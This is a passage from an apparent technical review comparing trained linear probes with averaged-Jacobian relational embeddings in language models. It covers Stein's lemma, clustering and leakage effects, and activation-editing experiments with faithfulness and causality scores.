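| LRC-style variant | 64.5 | 73.0 | 57.5 | 79.9 | 57.6 |
| DaP | 72.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| The model itself | 90.0 | 89.5 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 82.3 |

DaP does best among the linear methods on everything except object names. With so few labels, the probe mostly detects what the object is, which helps with names and hurts with colours. DaP also chose correctly 51% of the time among 27 colours missing from its estimation images, compared with 72% for the model. A trained probe can't choose among colours missing from its training images. When de Senneville and colleagues edited the image vectors along DaP's directions, the model gave the intended colour in 83.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for a probe trained on 256 images per colour.

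When any word could be the answer, DaP without the constant term agreed with the model on only 13–15% of objects for questions about colour, material, shape and activity, and sometimes answered "taxi" to a question about colour. Adding the constant raised agreement to 36% for concepts in the estimation images but lowered it to 7% for new ones, because the constant favoured the answers it was estimated from. The slope factor in an LRE counters a similar problem. De Senneville and colleagues instead used the constant only to select the 200 most plausible answers and used the matrix to choose among them, which gave 30–32% agreement for both groups.

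They also tested whether a single matrix could work for every question. A matrix built for one attribute worked well above chance on the others, but for activities and object names, using another question's matrix lowered the score by up to 28 points. A gap remained when they used the same 64 objects for every matrix and changed only the question. So the question affects the derivative as well as the constant, and an average over unrelated contexts, like the one in the Jacobian lens, would probably lose some of what the model uses to answer a specific question.

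## When a trained probe and an averaged derivative should agree

Least-squares regression and the averaged Jacobian both give a matrix that maps the subject representation s to the object state o. The two matrices are identical in one idealised case. If they differ, at least one assumption of that case is false, so it helps to know what effect each false assumption has.

### The Gaussian benchmark

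Suppose that:

- the subject representations follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution;
- the object state depends on s alone, so that o = F(s);
- the researcher fits the regression to the model's own object states, with unlimited subjects and no penalty on large weights.

Start with one dimension, where s has mean μ, variance σ² and density p. A Gaussian density satisfies p′(s) = −(s − μ)p(s)/σ². Integrating by parts, and using the fact that p vanishes at infinity, gives

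E[F′(s)] = ∫F′(s)p(s)ds = −∫F(s)p′(s)ds = ∫F(s)(s − μ)p(s)ds / σ² = Cov(F(s), s)/σ².

The left side is the mean derivative, and the right side is the formula for the least-squares slope. With many coordinates the same argument gives

E[J(s)] = Cov(F(s), s) Cov(s)⁻¹.

This result is Stein's lemma. Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023) apply it in *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* to engineering problems where nobody can differentiate the simulator, so researchers run it at random settings and fit a line to the results. They note that the fitted slope estimates the average gradient over those settings, not the gradient at any single point. The right comparison for a regression is therefore an averaged Jacobian.

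The lemma doesn't require F to be linear. If F(s) = s³ and s is a standard Gaussian, the mean derivative and the regression slope are both 3, but the fitted line explains only 60% of the variance in the output. So agreement between the two matrices is not evidence for claim (b), that the model's computation is close to linear.

The constants can differ even when the slopes agree, because the LRE's constant is biased. In one dimension, the constants differ by σ²E[F″(s)]. For F(s) = s² and standard Gaussian s, regression gives a constant of 1 and the LRE algorithm gives −1.

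If F is exactly affine, the matrices agree whatever the distribution of s, so the Gaussian assumption only matters when F is curved.

### Clustered subjects

Subject representations probably aren't Gaussian for a relation like "plays the instrument". If trumpeters have similar representations, and so do guitarists, the representations form clusters, and the model may give almost the same output throughout a cluster.

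Let F(s) = tanh(s), which is steep near zero and flattens out towards 1 and −1, and suppose half the subjects are at 1.5 and half at −1.5. The regression slope is the slope of the line through the two points, tanh(1.5)/1.5 = 0.603. The Jacobian is the derivative of F, which is 1 − tanh²(1.5) = 0.181 at both points. The regression slope is 3.3 times the mean derivative because the line between the clusters spans the steep part of F, while the derivatives are taken where F is flatter.

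Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, extend the Gaussian calculation to mixtures of several Gaussians. The total covariance is the average covariance within clusters plus the covariance between the cluster means. Stein's lemma applies within each cluster, so the regression slope is a blend of tangents and secants. If the two clusters have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average derivative is 0.239, the average output in the right-hand cluster is 0.861, and the slope is

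(0.25 × 0.239 + 1.5 × 0.861) / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.54.

| Distribution of subjects | Regression slope | Mean derivative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points at ±1.5 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| Two clusters around ±1.5 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| One Gaussian with the same variance as the clusters | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 |

Hernandez and colleagues measured this kind of gap in GPT-J to justify the slope factor β. For pairs of subjects, they integrated the Jacobian along the straight line from one subject representation to the other, which gives the true change in the output. They divided this true change by the change the averaged Jacobian predicts in the same direction. The ratio was 2.5 for the sport an athlete plays, 3.1 for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 for capitals and 4.3 for the birthplace associated with a name.

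The tanh example falls inside this range only because of where the points are. With points at ±1 the ratio would be 1.8, and at ±2 it would be 6.8. The example shows that flattening is enough to produce such ratios, but not that it causes them in GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the ratios to layer normalisation, which discards the overall scale of a hidden state, so a derivative can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. Saturated attention weights are another plausible cause.

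Curvature can also make the derivative larger than the regression slope. With F(s) = s³ and subjects at ±1, the regression slope is 1 and the derivative is 3, so the best β would be below 1. All four measured ratios are well above 1, which suggests that GPT-J's output is flatter around real subjects than between them. That makes sense if the model has a definite answer for each subject.

A single β can correct the map only if the ratio is similar in every relevant direction. The measured ratios vary by a factor of 1.7 between relations, and all exceed the 2.25 that Hernandez and colleagues used for GPT-J. If F is flat around every subject, the derivative is zero and no β will help, although a probe could separate the clusters easily.

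*Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) gives a generalised lemma that is exact for non-Gaussian distributions. It multiplies the output by a "score function" instead of s. For first derivatives, the score function is −∇log p(s), which is linear in s only for a Gaussian. Using it here would require estimating how the density of hidden states changes in thousands of dimensions, which is much harder than fitting a probe.

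### The same information at other positions

The model doesn't have to get the object from s. Attention in early layers may already have copied information about Miles Davis to later tokens, and the state at "Miles" may contain some of it too. Let r stand for these other states, and suppose that

o = As + Br, where r = Cs + noise.

The Jacobian with respect to s holds r fixed, so it equals A. Regression on s alone lets r vary with s, so its slope is A + BC. For example, if o = 0.3s + 0.7r and r is an exact copy of s, the derivative is 0.3 and the regression slope is 1. Everything here is linear, and the regression correctly describes how outputs vary between musicians, but its slope overstates the effect of changing s by itself.

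Hernandez and colleagues describe this leakage as a problem for editing. When they replace s after layer ℓ, the layers before ℓ have already passed information about the original subject to other positions. More information has leaked when the edit is deeper, and edit success falls at earlier layers than faithfulness does. Leakage could also make a slope factor above 1 useful, because it shrinks the derivative relative to the regression slope. But leakage probably doesn't explain the ratios of 2.5 to 4.3, since both the path integral and the averaged Jacobian use derivatives with respect to s only.

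### Labels and small samples

Most probes predict a label, such as "trumpet", rather than the object state. If the labels come from a database, the regression slope in the benchmark equals the mean gradient of the true answer's probability given s. The model may never compute this probability.

The mismatch is milder when the labels are the model's own answers. Suppose the probability of "trumpet" is g(w·s), so it depends on s only through the direction w. Under the Gaussian assumption, the least-squares slope is E[g′(w·s)]w. This slope points along w, but its length depends on how sharply the probability changes, so only directions are comparable.

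Regression depends far more on the number of examples than differentiation does. Suppose F is exactly linear, with matrix W, and s has 4,096 coordinates. One Jacobian gives all of W. Eight subjects give regression only seven independent differences, and infinitely many matrices fit them. The usual choice is the smallest such matrix, which Raanes and colleagues' pseudo-inverse formula returns. It sends every direction orthogonal to those seven differences to zero. If s varies equally in all directions, the expected estimate is 7/4,096 of W, or about 0.2%.

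Real hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so regression does better in practice than this calculation suggests. But the calculation explains why a regression on eight examples was less faithful than an LRE in Hernandez and colleagues' experiments. The regression would have been less faithful even if GPT-J's computation had been perfectly linear, so the result is weak evidence about how the two methods would compare when hundreds of subjects are available.

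### Regularisation and correlated features

In the Gaussian benchmark, ridge regression with a penalty λ on large weights changes the slope from E[J] to

E[J] Cov(s) (Cov(s) + λI)⁻¹.

Ridge regression multiplies the probe's weight along a direction where s has variance v by v/(v + λ). This removes almost all the weight along directions with little variance, even if the model relies on them. As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches that of E[J]Cov(s). For two classes, this is also the direction of the difference between the class means, so the difference-of-means probe is an extreme case of ridge regression.

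Suppose s has two Gaussian features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the model answers "trumpet" when s₁ is positive and "guitar" otherwise. The second feature might be "plays jazz". The direction the model uses is (1, 0). The difference of means points along

Cov(s)(1, 0) = (1, 0.9),

because trumpeters also have higher values of s₂. The table compares several probes trained on the model's answers, and adds a readout that looks only at the second feature. The last two columns give the share of subjects for which the readout's answer matches the model's, and the correlation between the readout's score and s₁.

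| Readout | Direction | Cosine to (1, 0) | Same answer | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 0) | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | (1, 0.31) | 0.96 | 97% | 0.99 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (1, 0.76) | 0.80 | 94% | 0.98 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0.9) | 0.74 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 0 | 86% | 0.90 |

With unlimited data, plain least squares recovers (1, 0) exactly. It gives jazz no weight, because s₂ doesn't improve the prediction once s₁ is known. Probes fail here when they have too few examples to separate the features, when regularisation prevents them from separating the features, or when the model's own feature can't be computed linearly from s. A Jacobian of the model's score would give (1, 0) from a single subject.

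### What each measure of agreement ignores

The last row of the table has a cosine of zero but matches the model's answer for 86% of subjects, so whether two methods agree depends on how agreement is measured.

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Same top token | The most likely answer | Probabilities, and how often a constant guess would be right |
| KL divergence | All the probabilities in a chosen set of answers | Tokens outside the set, and how the model reaches its answer |
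| Cosine | The angle between two directions | How much the states vary along each direction, and the size of the effect |
| Subspace overlap | The angles between two sets of directions | Which directions within each set matter most |
| Effect of an edit | The model's answer after a change to s | How the model processes unedited states, and copies of the information elsewhere |

Comparing two maps by top-token agreement or KL divergence requires a common reference output from the model. When Valer and colleagues compared their KL-based probe with an LRE, the two methods needed different prompts, and the model didn't always give the same answer under both. When the answers differ, each map can match the model and still disagree with the other.

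Subspace overlap depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for a direction in Llama-3.1-8B associated with "overthinking", where the model usually gets a question right but goes wrong in a long chain of reasoning. The direction from medical questions and the one from science and maths questions had a cosine of 0.44 in the full 4,096-dimensional space, and 0.87 after projection onto the three directions along which the states vary most.

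The higher cosine is less impressive than the lower one because random directions align more closely in fewer dimensions. Ignoring sign, the cosine between two random directions averages 0.5 in three dimensions and about 0.01 in 4,096. Liu's better evidence for a shared subspace is that the cosine rose to 0.97 with ten dimensions, where chance alignment is much weaker than in three.

### Accurate probes that point in different directions

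Liu also compared two ways of classifying failures as overthinking, factual errors or broken chains of logic. A trained probe and contrastive vectors, which are differences of means, had modest and nearly equal accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The cosines between the probe's weights and the contrastive vectors were only 0.23–0.54.

A more extreme case comes from Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, for example a developer's instruction to answer in JSON and a user's instruction to answer in plain prose. From the hidden state at the end of the prompt, they predicted whose instruction the model would follow. They used three probes:

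- the difference of class means, μ₊ − μ₋, with a peak accuracy of 81%;
- a covariance-corrected version, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance within the classes, with a peak of 97%;
- logistic regression, with a peak of 92%.

Ignoring sign, the average cosine across layers was 0.022 between the difference of means and the corrected version, 0.069 between the difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.296 between the corrected version and logistic regression. The first value is close to what random directions would give. The ordering was the same in two other models.

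Balp-Straffon and colleagues overstate the similarity of the three probes when they call them equivalent as classifiers. The difference of means barely improved on the 80% accuracy of a classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the instructions and which side had which instruction. The other two probes clearly improved on that baseline, but the cosine between them is only about 0.3.

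The corrected direction is by definition the difference of means multiplied by Σ⁻¹, so the cosine of 0.022 between them shows that hidden states vary far more along some directions than others. Suppose two classes differ by 1 along a coordinate with standard deviation 1, and by 0.02 along an independent coordinate with standard deviation 0.01. The difference of means is (1, 0.02) and the corrected direction is (1, 200), which gives a cosine of 0.025. If the classes are Gaussian, a classifier using the difference of means is right 69% of the time, and one using the corrected direction is right 87% of the time. The correction gives the second coordinate a large weight because the difference there, though small, is twice the standard deviation.

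A probe's weights and a gradient are both readouts, vectors whose dot product with a state gives a score, while a difference of means is a displacement from one group of states to another. Multiplying a gradient by the covariance of the states makes it comparable to a displacement. In the trumpet example, this turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.9), so the derivative and the difference of means agree completely, although the cosine between them was 0.74 before the multiplication. The correlation between two readouts' scores on real subjects is usually more informative than the cosine between the readouts.

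Two readouts with a low cosine similarity can make similar predictions on ordinary hidden states but have very different effects when used to edit those states. The corrected direction separated the outcomes best, but adding it to Llama's hidden states raised the share of coherent answers that followed the developer only from 13% to 16%. Adding an average of four logistic probes raised it to 53%.

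### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

A cosine also depends on the coordinates a particular model uses, whereas linearity can be more stable. Marconato and colleagues proved this for the final hidden state.

In the simplest case, two models have hidden states of the same size, their final states and unembedding vectors span the whole space, and they assign the same probability to every next token after every text. Then their final states h and h′ must satisfy h = Mh′ for some invertible matrix M. Now suppose a relation is linear in one model, so that the state after context and question is an affine function of the state after the context alone:

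h(context + question) = A h(context) + a.

Substituting h = Mh′ and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

h′(context + question) = M⁻¹AM h′(context) + M⁻¹a.

So the relation is linear in the other model too.

The full theorem covers models with hidden states of different sizes and states that don't fill the space. The matrix M then connects only the parts of the states that affect the token scores, because the other parts can be distorted in any way without changing a prediction. The all-or-none result therefore also requires that the directions distinguishing the possible answers, and everything the affine map uses from the context's state, lie in the part that affects the scores.

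The theorem doesn't guarantee that angles between probes are the same in equivalent models. A readout w in the first model corresponds to Mᵀw in the second, so two probes could be nearly perpendicular in one model and nearly parallel in the other while giving exactly the same predictions in both. Similarly, Marconato and colleagues note that the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, but in an equivalent model the steps only have to be parallel within the part of the representation that affects the scores. Parallel steps still appear in ordinary plots of real models, so training or architecture probably constrains representations more than the theorem does.

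The guarantee requires identical probabilities and a shared vocabulary, and two separately trained models never match exactly. It also covers only claim (a), not how the model computes the answer. If s is the subject's state after the last layer and the relation comes later in the prompt, the derivative of o with respect to s is exactly zero, since no attention layers remain. A relation could satisfy the theorem perfectly there even though the Jacobian is zero.

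### When both methods fail

A trained probe and an averaged derivative can also agree because both miss a real dependence. Let s have two independent Gaussian features with mean zero, and let the score for "trumpet" be s₁s₂. The mean derivative is (E[s₂], E[s₁]) = (0, 0), and by Stein's lemma the regression slope is also zero, even though s determines the score.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that this kind of encoding cannot occur where the model reads a feature through a linear operation, such as the unembedding. Their theorem is that such a feature must lie in a fixed subspace. But they define the relevant features as those a linear readout can recover, so the theorem adds little to that assumption.

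Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced the linear unembedding with a small non-linear network. In one solution, the model was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was right only about 20% of the time. With other random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe worked too. So a model with a non-linear readout can learn a non-linear code but doesn't have to. The MLPs in a language model's middle layers also process hidden states non-linearly, so some facts in s could be encoded non-linearly.

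The relation between companies and their CEOs is the obvious candidate for a case where neither method works, but the regression that failed on it had only eight examples. Nearly every company in the dataset has a different CEO, so a classifier would almost never have seen a held-out company's CEO during training. A fair test would need a model that can correctly name many more CEOs than GPT-J can, and would have to fit a map to the object states or unembedding vectors instead of training a classifier. Neither method has worked so far, but that may be partly because nobody has had enough data to run the probe.

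The table lists the main possible explanations for each combination of results. A method succeeds if it predicts the model's answers for new subjects clearly better than always guessing the same answer.

| Outcome | Candidate explanations |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | The computation from s to o is close to affine. Or it is curved, but its average slope is good enough to pick the top answer. Or there are few possible answers, and a coarse property of the subject is enough to choose among them. |
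| Only the probe succeeds | The output is flat around each subject, so the derivative is too small or points the wrong way. Or the model gets the answer from other positions, or has finished using s by that layer. Or the probe relies on a correlated feature. Or the layer or β is wrong for the derivative. |
| Only the derivative succeeds | The probe has too few examples. Or regularisation has suppressed a low-variance direction that the model uses. Or the labels differ from the model's answers. Or the test includes answers absent from the probe's training data. |
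| Neither succeeds | The object has a non-linear code in s. Or s doesn't contain the object at that layer. Or the effects on different subjects cancel in the average. Or the probe has too little data and the derivative also fails for one of the reasons above. |

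## Evidence from interventions on activations

Testing claim (c), that the model uses the direction a method found, requires editing the hidden state. Comparing two readouts isn't enough, because they can agree on every subject while relying on a feature that the model ignores. LREs do well on editing tests, even for some relations where they predict the model's answers badly. This can happen because a successful edit is easier to achieve than a correct prediction.

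### From a map to an edit

Suppose the LRE for "plays the instrument" is accurate. Miles Davis has subject representation s and object state o, and the guitarist Cat Stevens has s′ and o′. Then

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the constant:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s), so s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).

Adding this difference to s should make the model complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Hernandez and colleagues found that the edit has to be larger than this to work well, so they left out the factor 1/β and used

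Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

In GPT-J, where β is 2.25, the edit is therefore 2.25 times as long as the LRE itself implies.

The ordinary inverse W⁻¹ works badly, and the singular value decomposition shows why. It describes W as a set of perpendicular input directions v_i, each of which W stretches by a singular value σ_i and turns into an output direction u_i. Inverting W means dividing by these values:

Δs = sum over i of [u_i·(o′ − o) / σ_i] v_i.

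When σ_i is tiny, dividing by it magnifies any error in o′ − o. Suppose W scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the two musicians differ by (2, 1) along these directions. If the model were perfectly linear, their object states would differ by (4, 0.01). If they actually differ by (4, 0.1), because the model is slightly nonlinear or W is slightly wrong, the inverse gives an edit of (2, 10). A low-rank pseudo-inverse, written W†, drops the directions with small singular values. Here it gives (2, 0), which is much closer to the true difference of (2, 1).

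The unwanted 10 would be harmless in a linear model because W would shrink it back to 0.1, but in a transformer it moves the hidden state far from anything the later layers normally process.

Hernandez and colleagues chose the rank separately for each relation, from 17 to 243 of GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. Edit success rose with rank up to about 256 and then fell, while faithfulness stayed level. This is expected because a prediction multiplies by the small singular values, while an edit divides by them.

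### Causality scores in GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues computed the causality score by adding Δs to the hidden state at the subject's last token, after one layer. They counted the edit as a success if the first token of the new object became the model's top prediction. Causality averaged 0.81 across relations, compared with 0.59 for faithfulness, and was higher for every relation in their results except comparatives and constellations.

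| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Currency of a country | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Comparative of an adjective | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country of a city | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Instrument of a musician | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Headquarters of a company | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| CEO of a company | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Father of a person | 0.07 | 0.28 |
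| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The generated text stayed fluent in the published examples. After an edit from Apple to Google, GPT-J completed "Siri was created by" with "Google" and went on to mention Google Maps.

The average of 0.81 is somewhat inflated, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise this score. Relations with only two objects are also easy, because an edit that merely disrupts the original answer will often produce the other one. For example, the edits for the age group associated with an occupation always worked.

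The LRE edits are better judged against what the paper calls the oracle, which replaces s with s′ outright, than against a perfect score. The oracle involves no linear approximation, so it shows how much any edit to this one state could be expected to achieve. The success of the LRE edits rose and fell closely with the oracle's across the layers of GPT-J for the relations plotted. The paper also tests replacing s with o′ itself or with the unembedding vector of the new object. Neither behaved like the LRE edit, so the edit doesn't work simply by writing the answer where later attention heads can copy it.

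Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality. In GPT-J, the correlation across relations was 0.84 when Hernandez and colleagues chose layers and ranks for causality, and 0.74 when they chose them for faithfulness. It was also high in GPT-2-XL (0.85) and LLaMA-13B (0.83). However, 0.84 is the most favourable estimate for GPT-J, because they picked β to maximise the correlation. At β = 1 it was only 0.58, which still shows a clear association.

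### Why edits can succeed where predictions fail

The contrast is sharpest for the CEO relation, where causality is 0.31 and faithfulness is 0.06. To predict a company's CEO, the LRE has to extract one name out of hundreds from the company's representation. For an edit, the researchers supply the new CEO's object state, taken from a run on another company, so the LRE only has to give the direction in which to change the original company's representation.

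The edit also does not depend on the constant b. The LRE algorithm's estimate of b is biased, and this error can make predictions wrong for every subject, but it does not affect the edits.

Finally, an edit can work even when the map misestimates the size of the change, because the model's later layers can compensate for the error. In the earlier example F(s) = tanh(s), if guitarists are at −1.5 and trumpeters at 1.5, turning a guitarist into a trumpeter takes a step of 3. The outputs differ by 1.81 and the derivative at both points is 0.181, so the formula for Δs gives a step of 10, more than three times the size needed. The edited state lands at 8.5, far beyond any real trumpeter, but tanh is almost exactly 1 there, so the answer is still "trumpet".

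A high causality score is therefore weak evidence for claim (b), that the computation is close to linear. If the model gives one answer throughout each region of the space, an edit only has to reach the right region to change the output as intended.

### Leakage around a single-layer edit

The leakage described in the previous section limits how well any edit to a single state can work, because the model can still get "trumpet" from later tokens such as "plays". Hernandez and colleagues found that the oracle and the LRE edits become less successful at about the same layers, so errors in the linear map can't be the main reason that late edits fail. Leakage may also partly explain the lower correlation of 0.74, because the best layer for prediction can be too late for an edit to work.

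Looped transformers, which pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, have a more extreme version of this problem. Wang and Reid (2026) edited two of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and each loop tends to reconstruct the original content, so an edit works only if it is repeated in every remaining loop. Huginn-0125 repeats a core of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and feeds the encoded prompt back in each time. Replacing that encoding with a different prompt's, even late in the run, changed the final answer to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. Information in Huginn's hidden state lasted only about two rounds without being refreshed. An edit to such a state could therefore easily fail even though the model uses the state at every step.

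### One direction for each concept

Editing the subject at every layer is one way to reduce leakage. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, combine it with the linear relational concepts (LRCs) mentioned earlier, which are directions for relation-object pairs such as "located in France". They build each one as follows:

1. Take up to 20 prompts for the relation, spread as evenly as possible over its objects, and compute an LRE from them. Use an object state from before the last layer (layer 21 of 32 in Llama 2 7B), averaged over all the tokens of the object.
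2. Apply the inverted map, W†(o − b), to the object state of every training prompt whose answer is "France". They use a rank of 192.
3. Average the results and scale the average to length 1. This gives v_France.

To classify a new city, they take the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's hidden state. To move Paris from France to Germany, they add

Δh = α‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

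to the hidden state h at the last token of "Paris", at every layer. The scale α is 0.075 in Llama 2 7B and 0.05 in GPT-J. Each push is small compared with h, but the residual stream carries it forward, so the pushes add up.

Averaging over the object's tokens lets the method distinguish names that begin with the same token, such as "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton", which an LRE can't do. But every object needs its own training examples, so Chanin and colleagues excluded one-to-one relations such as capitals, which left 39 relations in the dataset.

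"Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models" compares linear relational concepts (LRCs) with a linear SVM and with the average hidden state for each object. The scores are the same in the 2023 preprint and the published version.

| Method | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 7B causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
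| LRC from the first object token and last layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

An edit counts as a success here if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if neither is the model's top answer. This test is more lenient than the one Hernandez and colleagues used, so 0.84 on GPT-J isn't an improvement on their 0.81.

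The variant in the second row keeps the original LRE's choice of object state. On Llama, it is about as accurate as the SVM, but its edits work as well as the full method's. So the derivative seems to help mainly with editing, while most of the gain in accuracy comes from using an earlier layer and all the object's tokens.

The advantage in accuracy is also less secure than it looks in the table, which gives every relation equal weight. When Chanin and colleagues gave every test subject equal weight, the gap on Llama shrank from 8 points to about 3, though it was still statistically significant in all five random splits of the data. On GPT-J the gap almost disappeared. LRCs were ahead in three splits and the SVM in two, with one significant difference in each direction. LRCs therefore gain most on relations with few subjects, where the SVM has little training data. For edits, the LRCs' advantage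 on GPT-J was 13–17 points and highly significant in every split.

The comparison of edits isn't quite fair to the SVM, because its weights are a readout, and a good readout is not necessarily a good direction in which to move the state, as the previous section explained. The averages are also at a disadvantage if the average states for France and Germany share a large component, because the two scaled vectors then nearly cancel when subtracted, and the edit is short.

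The best layer differed for classification and editing. Classification accuracy rose with later subject layers up to about layer 19 of Llama and then fell quickly, whereas edits worked best with directions from earlier layers. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the early layers haven't yet added all the facts about a subject that a classifier needs.

#### The same-object failure

Chanin and colleagues built LREs from a single example each and used each LRE to find the direction for one object. Accuracy was 0.69 and causality 0.70 when the example had a different object from the target, but both scores fell to 0.31 when it had the same object. This looks paradoxical, because it means an example about a Chinese city was much better for finding "located in France" than an example about Paris. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suspected that examples with other objects act as a kind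 of regularisation.

The algebra suggests a simpler reason. If the LRE comes from one subject s₀ with object state o₀, its constant is b = o₀ − Ws₀, so the direction for an object state o is

W†(o − b) = W†Ws₀ + W†(o − o₀).

If s₀ represents Paris and the target is France, o is close or identical to o₀, and the second term nearly vanishes. The first term is a filtered copy of Paris's own representation, which includes much that is unrelated to France. If s₀ represents Suzhou instead, the second term contains the contrast between France and China that a classifier or an edit needs. This may not be the whole explanation, but it is easy to test by keeping the W computed from Paris, replacing the direction with W†(o − ō), where ō is the average object state over other countries, and checking whether the scores recover.

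### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens provides a direction for every token in the vocabulary, so it can be used for edits without choosing a relation. Gurnee and colleagues exchange two concepts in a hidden state h. With lens vectors v₁ for "Spanish" and v₂ for "French", they write

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + r,

where r is perpendicular to both vectors, and replace h with

c₂v₁ + c₁v₂ + r.

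If the state contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", the intervention changes these to 0.5 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French" and leaves r unchanged. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are computed with a pseudo-inverse because the lens vectors aren't perpendicular, so dot products would count their overlap twice.

The spider and ant example described earlier is one of 50 two-step questions used to test such swaps. The intended answer ranked first in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "spider" vector might already have contained a little of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the vectors for the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from that concept.

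They also tested whether several relations use the same direction. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers to questions about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 relations involving countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and swaps between numbers succeeded least often. Either the model does arithmetic on small numbers some other way, or its directions for them differ from the lens's.

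#### A Spanish text that becomes French only when asked

The most revealing swap involves short passages whose language is obvious but never stated. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 several questions about each passage and swapped the language's lens vector at the tokens of the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the answers were:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
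|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages, with the first four kinds of answer changing in nearly every trial and the last two largely unaffected. But the lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so reading "Spanish" from a hidden state is not enough to determine whether the model is using that representation for the task.

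*J-Space* concludes that the model has at least two components or routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit report and flexible reasoning. That is plausible, but the swap affected only the question, so the model could simply have continued in Spanish by attending to the unedited words of the passage. This would be another case of leakage, in which the same direction may still be available at other positions. Repeating the swap at the passage's tokens would help distinguish leakage from a separate encoding.

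Another experiment gives better evidence for a separate encoding. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with line breaks at roughly the right width, which requires some record of line length. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the line length, it answered 46, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The model evidently tracks line length in a form that the lens doesn't show, and produces a lens-readable number when it needs one to answer a question.

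So claim (c) needs to specify a task as well as a relation, because it holds for the "Spanish" direction when the task is naming the language but not, at these positions, when the task is continuing the text.

#### Swaps in other models

The effect of an intervention also depends on the kind of edit. When Wang and Reid redirected a concept that Huginn had computed itself, they could make the model output a different word 98% of the time. But when they injected a new concept and asked Huginn to report it, the model failed in all 97 attempts. Ouro could report injected concepts. Wang and Reid link this to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of every loop to predict the next token.

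Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting models' internal features, reports that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and work better over fewer layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) erased the directions of false answers in Minerva-7B on 25 prompts, most of them of one type, and the response got worse in three cases. It concludes that the lens is more useful for reading than for intervening. This result is only suggestive because there were so few prompts, and the high success rates on Claude are evidence against it.

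### Edits that change only a probe

Unlike all of these experiments, the test in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) doesn't check the model's answer, though the paper describes it in the language of causal interventions. Diera and Scherp studied synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general terms, such as "animal" for "dog") and hyponyms (more specific ones, such as "beagle" for "dog"). For each relation, they put 1,000 word pairs from the lexical database WordNet into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained linear probes to identify the relation. No word appeared in both the training and test sets.

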